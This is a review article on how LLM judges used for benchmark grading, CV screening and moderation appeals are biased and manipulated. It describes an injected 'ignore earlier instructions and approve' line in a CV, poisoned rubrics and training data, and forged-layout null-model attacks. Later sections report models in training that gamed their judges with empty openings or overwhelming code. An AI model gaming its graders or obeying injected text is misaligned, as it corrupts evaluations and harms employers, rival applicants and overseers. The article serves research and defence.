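# Language models as judges in benchmark grading, résumé screening and moderation appeals: how they are misled and manipulated

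## How a language model becomes a judge, and who gains from its verdict

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted or trained to return a score, preference, label or ranking for the material it is given. Researchers use LLM judges to grade other models' answers, employers use them to screen job applications, and online platforms use them to help decide whether a post broke the rules. They are attractive mostly because they are cheaper. Careful human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, which compare an answer's wording with a reference solution, miss much of what makes an answer useful. In *From Code to Courtroom*, a review of LLM judges in software engineering, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) found one study from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from the first eight months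 of 2025.

### What goes in and what comes out

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the judge as a function:

R = P_θ(X_n, C)

X_n is the set of n items under review. C is the evaluation context, meaning the instructions, the rubric (the written criteria for scoring) and any worked examples. θ stands for the model's parameters and R for the result. When n = 1, the judging is pointwise, and the item gets a score or a label by itself. When n = 2, it is pairwise, and the output is the better of the two items. For larger sets, the output is a ranking. A longer definition from He and colleagues adds an optional reference answer to the inputs and an explanation to the outputs, though they note that the field has not yet settled on one definition. A reference answer lets the judge compare two texts instead of solving the problem itself, and an explanation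 gives a rejected applicant something to dispute.

The choice between pointwise and pairwise judging also affects how easily a verdict can be manipulated. In a 2024 experiment that Al Masoud and colleagues summarise, Raina and colleagues added short stock phrases to the texts being judged. The phrases raised absolute scores much more reliably than they changed pairwise comparisons in the texts' favour.

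Some judges are now commercial products. Alibaba sells access to one called PAI-Judge. In September 2026, TypeSafe introduced Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for yes/no, multiple-choice or scale questions in one pass, without writing any text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares the cost of picking the best of 16 answers. Jev, with one reference answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, cost $0.0051 per question, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning switched on cost $0.0827.

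### One job application, step by step

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, uses a made-up recruiting system as an illustration. The operator instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then supplies each candidate's CV. Filled out with the usual machinery, such a system works like this:

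1. Software extracts the text from the applicant's file. If it works from the stored characters and ignores the look of the page, white letters on a white background come through like any others.
2. A script joins the instructions, the job description, the rubric and the CV text into a single prompt.
3. The model continues the prompt, perhaps with some reasoning, and arrives at a score of, say, 66.
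4. Another script finds the number in the output. It may rescale it or average it over several runs.
5. The system compares the score with a cut-off, say 70, or sorts the applicants by score.
6. A recruiter invites the people above the line, or the software sends the rejections itself.

Outside text enters at the first step and reaches the model at the second. In a benchmark, this text is the answer from the model being tested. In a moderation appeal, it is the disputed post and whatever the user writes to defend it.

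The fifth step determines how much a small change in score matters. Four extra points lift an applicant at 66 over the cutoff but make no difference to one at 40, so the average shift in scores is a poor measure of the harm. If the employer interviews a fixed number of top-ranked applicants, each person moved into that group displaces someone else.

### Why a model can mistake evidence for instructions

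Prompt injection is text placed in the material under review so that the model treats it as part of its task. In instruction injection, the text gives the model a command. David C's example is a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In data injection, the candidate hides content that contains no command, such as a list of skills copied from the job advert, in the hope of a better match.

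The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the visitor's text in a slot that the database engine never executes. David C argues that LLMs have no such slot. The model predicts the next token from a single sequence, and a heading such as "candidate's CV" is only more tokens in that sequence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise explains in its guide to attacks on AI systems that generative models combine the data and instruction channels, so whoever controls a document can use it to issue instructions. The injection comes from a third party and often harms the model's own user, in this case the employer.

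Developers can make injections less likely to succeed by training models to prioritize the operator's instructions, marking off outside text with tags, or running a detector over it first. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and other text on a technology that lacks it, and thinks that nobody may ever fix the vulnerability completely. He therefore advises limiting what a successful injection can achieve. His post cites a rule, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party.

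The rule is workable for an email assistant. An LLM judge breaks it by design, because applicants have no authority to shortlist themselves, yet the system exists to shortlist them based on what they wrote. The operator can restrict little except the sixth step, for instance by having a person read every CV that the score would advance.

### Two kinds of pressure

A crafted input is text written or formatted to change the verdict without improving what is being assessed. In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam advertisement with hidden text aimed at an AI ad reviewer, though it knew of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer. There is firmer evidence that such an attack worked on the PAI-Judge service. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, Li and colleagues raised its average subscores from about 1.5 to over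 6.0 in a 2025 test by combining optimised text with a long irrelevant ending. Conventional attacks on the same service had failed.

The other pressure comes from an interested party, a person or organisation that gains from a particular verdict and can influence the input, the judge or the procedure. An applicant can influence only the input. A developer reporting results for its own model may be able to choose the judge, write its instructions and decide which of several runs to submit. A supplier of training data can influence the judge before anyone uses it. Al Masoud and colleagues cite an experiment by Tong and colleagues in which poisoning 1% of an evaluator's training data tripled the attacker's score. A user who has lost can contest the verdict and try to persuade the judge to change it.

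Someone who controls only the rubric can still distort a judge's verdicts. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) changed the written criteria but left the judge's parameters and the answers untouched. Their judge was Qwen3-14B, an open model that chose the better of two answers, and a second model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the rubric in response to the judge's supposed mistakes. The mistakes on a benchmark were real, but on the target material the researchers had labelled correct verdicts as wrong. DeepSeek-V3 was not told this and revised the rubric as if to improve it. Accuracy on the target material fell by up to 9.5% for judgments of helpfulness and up to 27.9% for judgments of harmlessness. Al Masoud and colleagues report that independent evaluators rated the biased rubrics higher in quality than the originals, so a careful read-through would probably not have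 caught the problem.

Where an attacker can intervene in the procedure seems to matter more than how cleverly the attack is worded. Al Masoud and colleagues also report that Maloyan and Namiot compared attacks inside submitted content with attacks on the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Attacks on the system prompt succeeded more often, by an average of 15 percentage points. The judges tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are old models now, so the gap is more informative than the absolute rates.

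There is less research on this than the number of papers suggests. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works on LLM judges and security and selected 45, published between 2020 and 2026. They favoured leading journals and conferences, and included a preprint only if one of its authors had more than 5,000 citations. Eight of the 45 study attacks on the judge itself. Their list of contexts ranges from code review to construction schedules but does not include recruitment.

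### Who stands where

The table sets out the usual arrangement in each setting. Individual benchmarks, employers and platforms differ, above all on reasons and appeals.

| Setting | Who supplies the material | Who gains | Who chooses the judge | Who sees the reasons | Who can contest the result | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark grading | The developer, through its model's answers | The developer of a high-scoring model | The benchmark's maintainers, or the developer if it runs the test | Whoever runs the test; the public if they release the outputs | Rival developers and anyone able to rerun the test | Rivals, and customers who choose a model by its rank |
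| Résumé screening | The applicant | The applicant who advances; the employer, which saves time | The employer or its software supplier | The recruiter, if the product displays them | The applicant, where the employer or the law provides a route | Applicants wrongly rejected; the employer that hires badly |
| Moderation appeals | The user who posted, and sometimes the people who reported the post | The user if the platform reverses its decision; the person who complained if it does not | The platform | The platform's reviewers; the user, as far as the platform explains itself | The user, through the appeal and any outside body | Users wrongly punished; people exposed to harmful material |

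In moderation appeals, the model may not give the verdict. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) divides moderation into four stages: labelling, detection, review and appeals, and auditing. It describes LLMs at the detection stage as specialists for grey cases, such as sarcasm, that smaller and faster models get wrong. At the appeal stage, the LLM mostly supports a human reviewer by summarising long evidence and drafting an explanation of the decision. A summary that omits the user's best point can still settle the case before the reviewer has read anything.

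### Agreement, and what it leaves out

Operators usually validate a judge by its agreement with people, the share of items on which judge and human graders reach the same verdict. The raw figure flatters a judge when nearly all the items belong in one category, so researchers often add Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) has a good example. Raw agreement on whether model outputs were coherent came to 85.2%, with a kappa of only 0.24, because almost everything was coherent. By the formula, chance alone would have produced about 81%.

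The direction of a judge's errors also matters. The same paper used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier built on an LLM, to decide whether models had complied with harmful requests. It matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 items, with an excellent kappa of 0.90. All five errors were false positives, in which the judge wrongly marked a response as compliant. This skew did little harm in that study, since it made the defences look weaker than they were. One-sided errors are much more worrying when somebody profits from a positive verdict.

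Two other measures show how a judge performs under interference. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a crafted input produces the verdict the attacker wanted. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change after an intervention that should not change them, or one whose merit is in question. When Subramanian swapped the order of two answers, the strongest decision models changed 7.7–12.9% of their verdicts on JudgeBench, a standard test for judges, and the small model Kev-4B changed 38.6%.

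Agreement is an average over ordinary cases, but a person trying to win looks for wording that makes the judge fail. The average is a poor guide to how hard that wording is to find. Subramanian measured both agreement and attack success on the same judges. The attack used pairs of answers from JudgeBench and LLMBar, where the better answer is already known, and added a "note to the evaluator" to the worse one. The attack success rate is the share of previously correct verdicts that the note reversed.

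| Judge | Correct on JudgeBench | Correct on LLMBar | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 88.3% | 0.0% |
| Mercury-Decide | 79.7% | 88.5% | 49.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 87.4% | 23.3% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 74.6% | 86.6% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning | 65.6% | 67.3% | 77.3% |

Mercury-Decide had the best LLMBar score of the 14 decision models, but a note made it reverse half its correct verdicts. Microsoft Decision-1 was less accurate on both tests, but the note barely affected it. An operator who chose by accuracy could easily pick the model that is easier to mislead. The general leaderboards for decision models would not help, because they don't measure robustness, although they predicted judging accuracy very well (correlations of 0.95 and 0.96).

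The low figures also need some caution, because Subramanian wrote the injected text for this test and ran it once, whereas a determined applicant can keep rewording. If each new wording had an independent 2.3% chance of success, thirty of them would give about an even chance that at least one worked. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests why the judge's security depends partly on how many tries an operator allows.

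An attacker can also use the agreement test itself to choose a harmful rubric. Ding and colleagues kept only the candidate rubrics whose agreement on held-out benchmark examples was at least as high as the original's, then picked the one that did the most damage on the target material.

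## Verdicts that change with order, length, layout or tone

A judge can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead it. Two answers with the same content may get different verdicts because one came first, used bullet points or named a source. Researchers isolate such an effect by changing only that feature, running the judge again and counting the verdicts that change.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested whether twelve features change a judge's verdicts, among them order, length, invented citations, emotional tone and authorship by the judge's own model. When a test required changing the text, a second model rewrote the answers, with instructions not to alter their correctness. The researchers also repeated each comparison unchanged, because a judge that picks its words partly at random sometimes gives different verdicts on the same comparison. With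 GPT-4o as the judge, swapping the order of two answers changed 22.4% of verdicts and repeating the comparison changed 7.5%, so only the difference, about 15 percentage points, is evidence of an order effect.

Content is easier to hold fixed when testing the effect of order than the effect of length. Swapping two answers changes neither of them, but a model that lengthens an answer may also make it clearer or introduce a mistake.

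### Order

Zheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both documented order effects in LLM judges in 2023. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) put the flip rates in Wang's paper and a later one at 25–50%. They then tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They measure position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins, so 0.10 means the first answer wins either 60% or 40% of the time. MT-Bench consists of open-ended questions with human preferences, while JudgeBench has harder items with objectively correct answers.

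| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The strongest judges show almost no position bias, even on harder items, but several of the cheap ones become much more biased on hard items. Repeating the same comparison in the same order would not have revealed this bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge from run to run (a reliability of 0.992) and also the most biased, because it kept favouring the same position. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4, so these figures may not hold for judges that reason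 before giving a verdict.

Order effects also vary with the task. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), where judges compare formal mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.0% in one order and 69.7% in the other. But *AgentLens* (2026) found order effects to be secondary in its overall checks on reviews of coding agents. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five somewhat older models pairs of identical answers and found almost no preference for either position. That test is probably too easy, because a judge allowed to declare a tie only has to notice that the texts are the same.

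### What swapping the order repairs

A judge may favour whichever of two equally good answers comes first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions (59%), but the sample is too small to rule out an even split.

| Presentation | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| X always first | 60% | 40% |
| Y always first | 40% | 60% |
| Average of both orders | 50% | 50% |

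X appears to lead by 20 points when the order is fixed. Averaging the results from both orders removes this lead because each answer comes first once. Suppose X would win with probability q if order had no effect, and coming first raises an answer's probability of winning by b. X then wins with probability q + b when it comes first and q − b when it comes second, which average to q. This works only if coming first helps both answers equally.

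The individual verdicts are no better than before. If the two runs are independent, X wins both with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, and so does Y. In the remaining 52% of pairs, the winner changes with the order. The consistent results in the other 48% are also misleading, because there is no difference between X and Y.

The 60% figure alone doesn't determine how many verdicts flip when the answers are swapped. A perfectly repeatable judge could choose the first answer regardless of content on 20% of pairs and choose the same answer in either order on the rest. Across both orders, it would pick the first answer 60% of the time, but only 20% of its verdicts would flip. Kimi K2.5 had almost no average bias, but a swap changed 9.5% of its verdicts, so it must have favoured the first answer on some pairs and the second on about as many others. The average matters most for a leaderboard built on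 thousands of comparisons, but an applicant whom the software compares with a rival only once gets a single verdict, which the order could decide.

A common correction is to run both orders and record a tie whenever the verdicts disagree. Some evidence supports discarding these verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the JudgeBench reference on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after a swap, but on only 47–51% of those where it flipped, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

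However, the correction can leave few decisive verdicts. *WARP* (2026) reports tie rates from 46% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 71% for DeepSeek V3.2. The correction can also discard correct verdicts. When Soumik applied it to LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. But on MT-Bench, where people sometimes call a tie themselves, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with them from 63.5% to 68.2%. Better instructions reduced Claude Sonnet 4's ties from 32.8% to 12.5% when Soumik asked it to score each criterion and reason step by step in both orders.

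### Length

According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), Saito and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4, used as a judge, tended to favour longer answers of comparable quality. Other researchers found the same bias that year in reward models, which score another model's answers during its training.

Norman and colleagues think length bias has largely disappeared. For all 21 judges they tested, the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was less than 0.011. They recommend that people validating judges stop treating length as a leading concern under standard pairwise rubrics, though they used only one rubric.

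Soumik's results make that recommendation look premature. He had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts, then measured bias as the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. The score was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among Norman's 21 judges, with correlations of 0.0011 and 0.0025.

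A correlation over naturally occurring answers doesn't separate the effect of length from that of other differences between the answers, while Soumik changed the length on purpose. His method is the better guide to what padding can achieve, although all his filler came from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges also responded to substance. When he cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases.

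### Layout and formatting

The most cited recent result on layout comes from *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), by Dev, Sloan and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. In some tests they changed only a text's white space (blank lines between paragraphs, extra spaces within lines, or indentation), and in others they lengthened, shortened or paraphrased the text. The judges in these tests were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Opus 4.5 judged only a separate set of agent transcripts, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the altered texts before the judges saw them.

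The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected label, averaged over the four judges. PERSUADE is a collection of student essays that the judges marked from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS mostly use yes-or-no verdicts on whether a response is harmful or unsafe.

| Material | Exact copies | White space changed (three tests) | Longer version | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 37.5% | 35.0–52.5% | 42.5% | 60.0% |
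| HarmBench | 68.2% | 50.0–61.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| FORTRESS | 83.3% | 72.5–82.5% | 65.0% | 57.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more damage than changes of wording, except on FORTRESS. The first column weakens that conclusion for the essays, where the judges matched the expected mark for only 37.5% of exact copies, so most of the apparent damage was present without any layout change. The HarmBench results support the conclusion better, since white-space changes lowered the judges' scores by 6 to 18 points compared with exact copies. But each test used only about ten texts, so one text can move a judge's score by about ten points. The study is a reason to test a judge for sensitivity to white space, but it is too small to show how large the effect is.

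Visible formatting has a much clearer effect. Soumik paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. On the same scale as for length, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at +0.10. To test whether markdown is simply easier to read, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73–97% for the four models that favoured it most, which is a large gap even though only two people took part.

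### Cited authority

Ye and colleagues added invented references to one answer in each pair. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 13.5% for Claude 3.5 to 33.8% for ChatGPT. Invented books and quotations had more influence than invented web addresses.

The effect persists in newer models. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, took 200 answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset and added source labels and evidence blocks to a copy of each without changing its substance, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the copy with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length did not explain this, since source labels alone were among the strongest triggers. In their explanations, the judges often described the cited copy as better supported or easier to verify.

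As Zhao and colleagues told the judges more and more firmly to ignore citations, wins for worse answers with citations fell to zero, but the judges also began to call ties where one answer was better. In these pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step in the argument. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 cases. A two-stage procedure worked better, with the judges choosing the better answer in 96.5–100% of cases. The first call rewrote both answers as plain records without citation formatting, and the second compared the records.

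### Persuasive language

In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (EMNLP 2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues added persuasive sentences, such as one about how hard the author worked, to wrong solutions of maths problems. They drew up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, and asked 14 judges to score them from 0 to 5 for correctness, which the added sentences should not affect.

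The table covers four of the judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5) on all six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases for each technique.

| Technique | What the added sentence claims | Cases where the score rose | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% |
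| Reciprocity | The author made an effort and trusts the judge to reflect it | 23 | 2.34% |
| Identity | A model that values logic will agree | 20 | 2.33% |
| Majority | Most people accept the solution | 11 | 1.41% |
| Flattery | The judge is expert enough to see its merit | 16 | 1.21% |
| Pity | The author worked under hard conditions | 7 | 0.89% |

The last column makes the techniques look more effective than they were, because it leaves out every case in which the score stayed level or fell. Claims of majority support lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six benchmarks, by 2.6–6.5%. The largest rise from a single technique was 8.0%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo (from 3.88 to 4.19), and the largest for GPT-4o was 4.2% (from 3.16 to 3.30). These shifts are small in absolute terms. It is arguably more worrying that GPT-4o gave flawed solutions an average of about 3 out of 5 without any persuasion. Combining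 techniques helped the attacker more. Appeals to consistency and identity together raised one set of Qwen 2.5 14B's scores by 10.6%.

Larger models were not reliably more resistant to persuasion. Consistency appeals raised the scores given by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen by 3.0–5.4% and those given by the 14-billion version by 1.6–3.4%. Warning the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques, including consistency, but did little against identity and reciprocity. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make it easier to persuade, because it included the persuasive claim in its reasoning. Hwang and colleagues tested these two remedies on one model and one benchmark. They also tested o4-mini, a reasoning model, with mixed results. On one benchmark, six of the seven techniques lowered the scores it gave, by as much as 17.9%.

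An emotional tone generally seems to be a poor way to win a judge's favor. When Ye and colleagues gave the better answer in a pair an emotional tone, judges usually became less likely to choose it. The drop was largest for fear and smallest for cheerfulness.

### When a weakness becomes a lever

To exploit a judge's bias, someone with a stake in the verdict needs to know which way a feature shifts it and to control that feature. A high flip rate doesn't help them if the changes go in both directions. Whoever runs the comparison usually controls the order, so an applicant can't exploit it, but a developer that tests its own model against a rival's can put its own answers first. Whoever writes the text controls its length, layout, citations and tone.

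A manipulation has to match the particular judge's bias, since padding would help with Gemini 2.5 Pro and slightly hurt with Claude Sonnet 4. Anyone who knows which public model an operator uses can test for the bias by submitting two versions of the same text to that model.

Most of these features sway a judge more when the candidates are close in merit. In Zhao's tests, the judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was plainly wrong, whatever citations it carried. Shortlisting, though, consists largely of close calls around the cut-off. A 4.2% rise would take the applicant who scored 66 to 68.8, still below the cut-off of 70, while an 8% rise would take them above it, to 71.3. These figures are not a forecast, because Hwang and colleagues tested only mathematics and name hiring as a subject for later work. But a filter that searches for hidden commands would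 not stop such an applicant, because honest applicants also use bullet points and references.

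## Answers without content that score highly, and the defences tested against them

A judge can be right to prefer a longer or better formatted answer, but a reply that ignores the question has no merit, so any credit it gets is the judge's error. Since 2024, researchers have submitted such replies to several well-known judges, and some of them scored higher than real answers.

### The same reply to every question

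In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. They tested it on three benchmarks, using GPT-4-1106-Preview, an OpenAI model from late 2023, as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, and the judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-1106-Preview itself. Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 instructions, and the judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

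The first null models returned self-praise or requests to win, and the judge chose them less than 1% of the time. The researchers then wrote a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt and contained a forged question with two empty answers. The judge seems to have misidentified the end of the submission and compared the forged answers instead of the real ones. In one of the two presentation orders, the trick also relied on position bias, because a judge comparing two identical blank answers tends to pick the first. The researchers designed the text to win in both orders, so swapping the answers would not have exposed it.

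To improve the reply further, they put a string of tokens in front of it and refined the string by random search. The search changes some of the tokens, queries the judge, and keeps the version with the lowest loss:

L(s) = −Σᵢ log p(null model wins | Iᵢ, s)

where s is the string and Iᵢ is one of the instructions used for the search. The researchers treated the benchmarks' own questions as secret and took these instructions from a public dataset. Ten instructions and 384 steps were enough for AlpacaEval 2.0.

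| Entry | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null model, forged layout only | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Null model, forged layout and searched string | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
| Best verified entry before October 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

The null model's lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is within the margin of error. AlpacaEval also listed unverified community entries, and the best of these had a raw win rate of 77.6%, slightly above the null model's.

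The length-controlled win rate corrects for length bias by estimating how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This can't help when a high score comes from something other than length, and it made the null model's result worse. The null model's reply was about 200 tokens long on Arena-Hard-Auto, compared with 662 for the best verified entry. The correction counted that shortness as a disadvantage and raised the model's AlpacaEval score by almost ten points.

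The forged layout barely worked on two open judges, winning 2.9% of length-controlled comparisons judged by Llama 3 8B and 0.4% of those judged by Llama 3 70B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models are worse at following instructions, and so less likely to follow forged ones. But after a longer search of 8,192 steps, the null model won about 95% with both judges. Resisting handwritten tricks therefore doesn't reliably show that a judge can resist an attacker who can query it thousands of times.

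Anyone who read the null model's output would have rejected it immediately, so a dishonest developer would more likely add the same kind of text to real answers. When Zheng and colleagues did this with answers from GPT-3.5, the win rate started high and rose above 90%. A maintainer who checked a few outputs would find answers that address the question, followed by some strange text, and might mistake that text for a formatting fault.

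Benchmark maintainers could keep the judge's prompt secret and publish only paraphrases of it. Zheng and colleagues tested this defence with Llama 3 8B as the judge. They ran the search on four paraphrased prompts, then submitted the resulting answer under the official prompt, which the search had never used. The answer won 92.1% of length-controlled comparisons.

### A blank answer marked correct

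Giving the judge a reference answer looks like an easy remedy, because the judge then only has to check whether two answers match. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges of this kind. They write the judge as a function:

J(q, a\*, o) → {YES, NO}

where q is the question, a\* the reference answer and o the response. They used ten responses without content: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six phrases, in four languages, that announce a solution but don't give one. The questions came from five datasets, which ranged from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition mathematics (AIME) and general reasoning. Every YES was a false positive.

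The table lists these errors alongside each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a standard test of whether a judge can match answers to references. The last column shows the worst result for any combination of response and dataset.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average false positive rate | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
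| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A program that answered every GSM8K question with a blank space would have scored 89% with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and 36% with GPT-4o. Yet both models look reliable by the usual standard of agreement with people, with a kappa of 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.90 for GPT-4o. Zhao, Liu and colleagues measured that agreement on ordinary model responses, few of which would be blank, so wrongly accepting blank answers hardly lowers it.

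The errors also vary with the questions in ways that are hard to predict. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty responses on one general dataset and 28.2% on AIME, while o1 accepted 17.6% on the school arithmetic and 0.4% on AIME. An operator who tested a judge on one subject could easily miss the problem in another.

### Why the reference answer doesn't prevent this

Al Masoud and colleagues attribute the fault to the judge's tendency to solve the question itself instead of assessing the response. Suppose the question is 17 + 25 and the reference answer is 42. The judge works out 42, sees that it matches the reference, and answers YES, even though the response contains only a colon. If they are right, a model that is better at solving problems could be a worse judge.

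The results on model size fit this account only partly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, rarely accepted empty responses, but its verdicts were almost unrelated to correctness (its agreement with human judgments had a kappa of 0.10). False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. A tendency to solve the question could explain the second rise but probably not the first.

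When researchers removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of high-school problems. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The researchers recommend leaving out the question for mathematics, but they warn that judges often need it in other subjects. For example, a judge can't mark the answer "Yes, after 1945" without knowing the question.

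Extra reasoning was an unreliable remedy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues had two judges reason step by step five times and took a majority vote. The overall false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, the rate rose for both judges, from 12.8% to 87.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. One would expect this if step-by-step reasoning leads the judge to solve the problem.

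A list of banned replies would also have gaps. The researchers searched automatically for phrases close in meaning to those they had used, and GPT-4o accepted one of these on 16.1% of the GSM8K questions. A simple script could reject blanks and punctuation, but to catch the rest it would need to recognise every way of starting an answer without finishing it.

### Models that find the fault in training

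Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered the one-token attack by accident while training a model by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model answered questions, and a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference. The reward was 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO. At some point the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its behaviour moved far from where it had started. It was producing opening phrases instead of solving problems, and the judge kept accepting them.

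A benchmark usually scores a finished model once, but a judge that supplies training rewards scores a huge number of attempts, and training reinforces any that happen to exploit a weakness in the judge. Exploiting a rare judging error can therefore become the model's normal behaviour, even if nobody intends to cheat.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), reports a similar exploit. An agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into actions where the judge expected ordinary content. The code overwhelmed the judge, which then passed failed attempts. Adding a general check on style stopped the exploit in later experiments.

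Judges without a reference answer have a different weakness because they have to assess correctness from the answer alone. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that models training against such judges learned to produce wrong but plausible answers. Stronger judges, combinations of judges, and prompts telling the judge to redo the calculation all failed to remove the errors. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before grading cut the false positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%.

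Solving the question first can help a judge that has no reference answer, because its own answer can serve as the reference, provided that it writes the answer down before the candidate's argument can influence it. The judges that went wrong by solving the question themselves already had a reference answer, so solving it was unnecessary and distracted them from checking what the response contained. The remedy will work only on questions that the judge can answer, so it offers little help with a hard research problem or an essay.

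### Retraining the judge on empty answers

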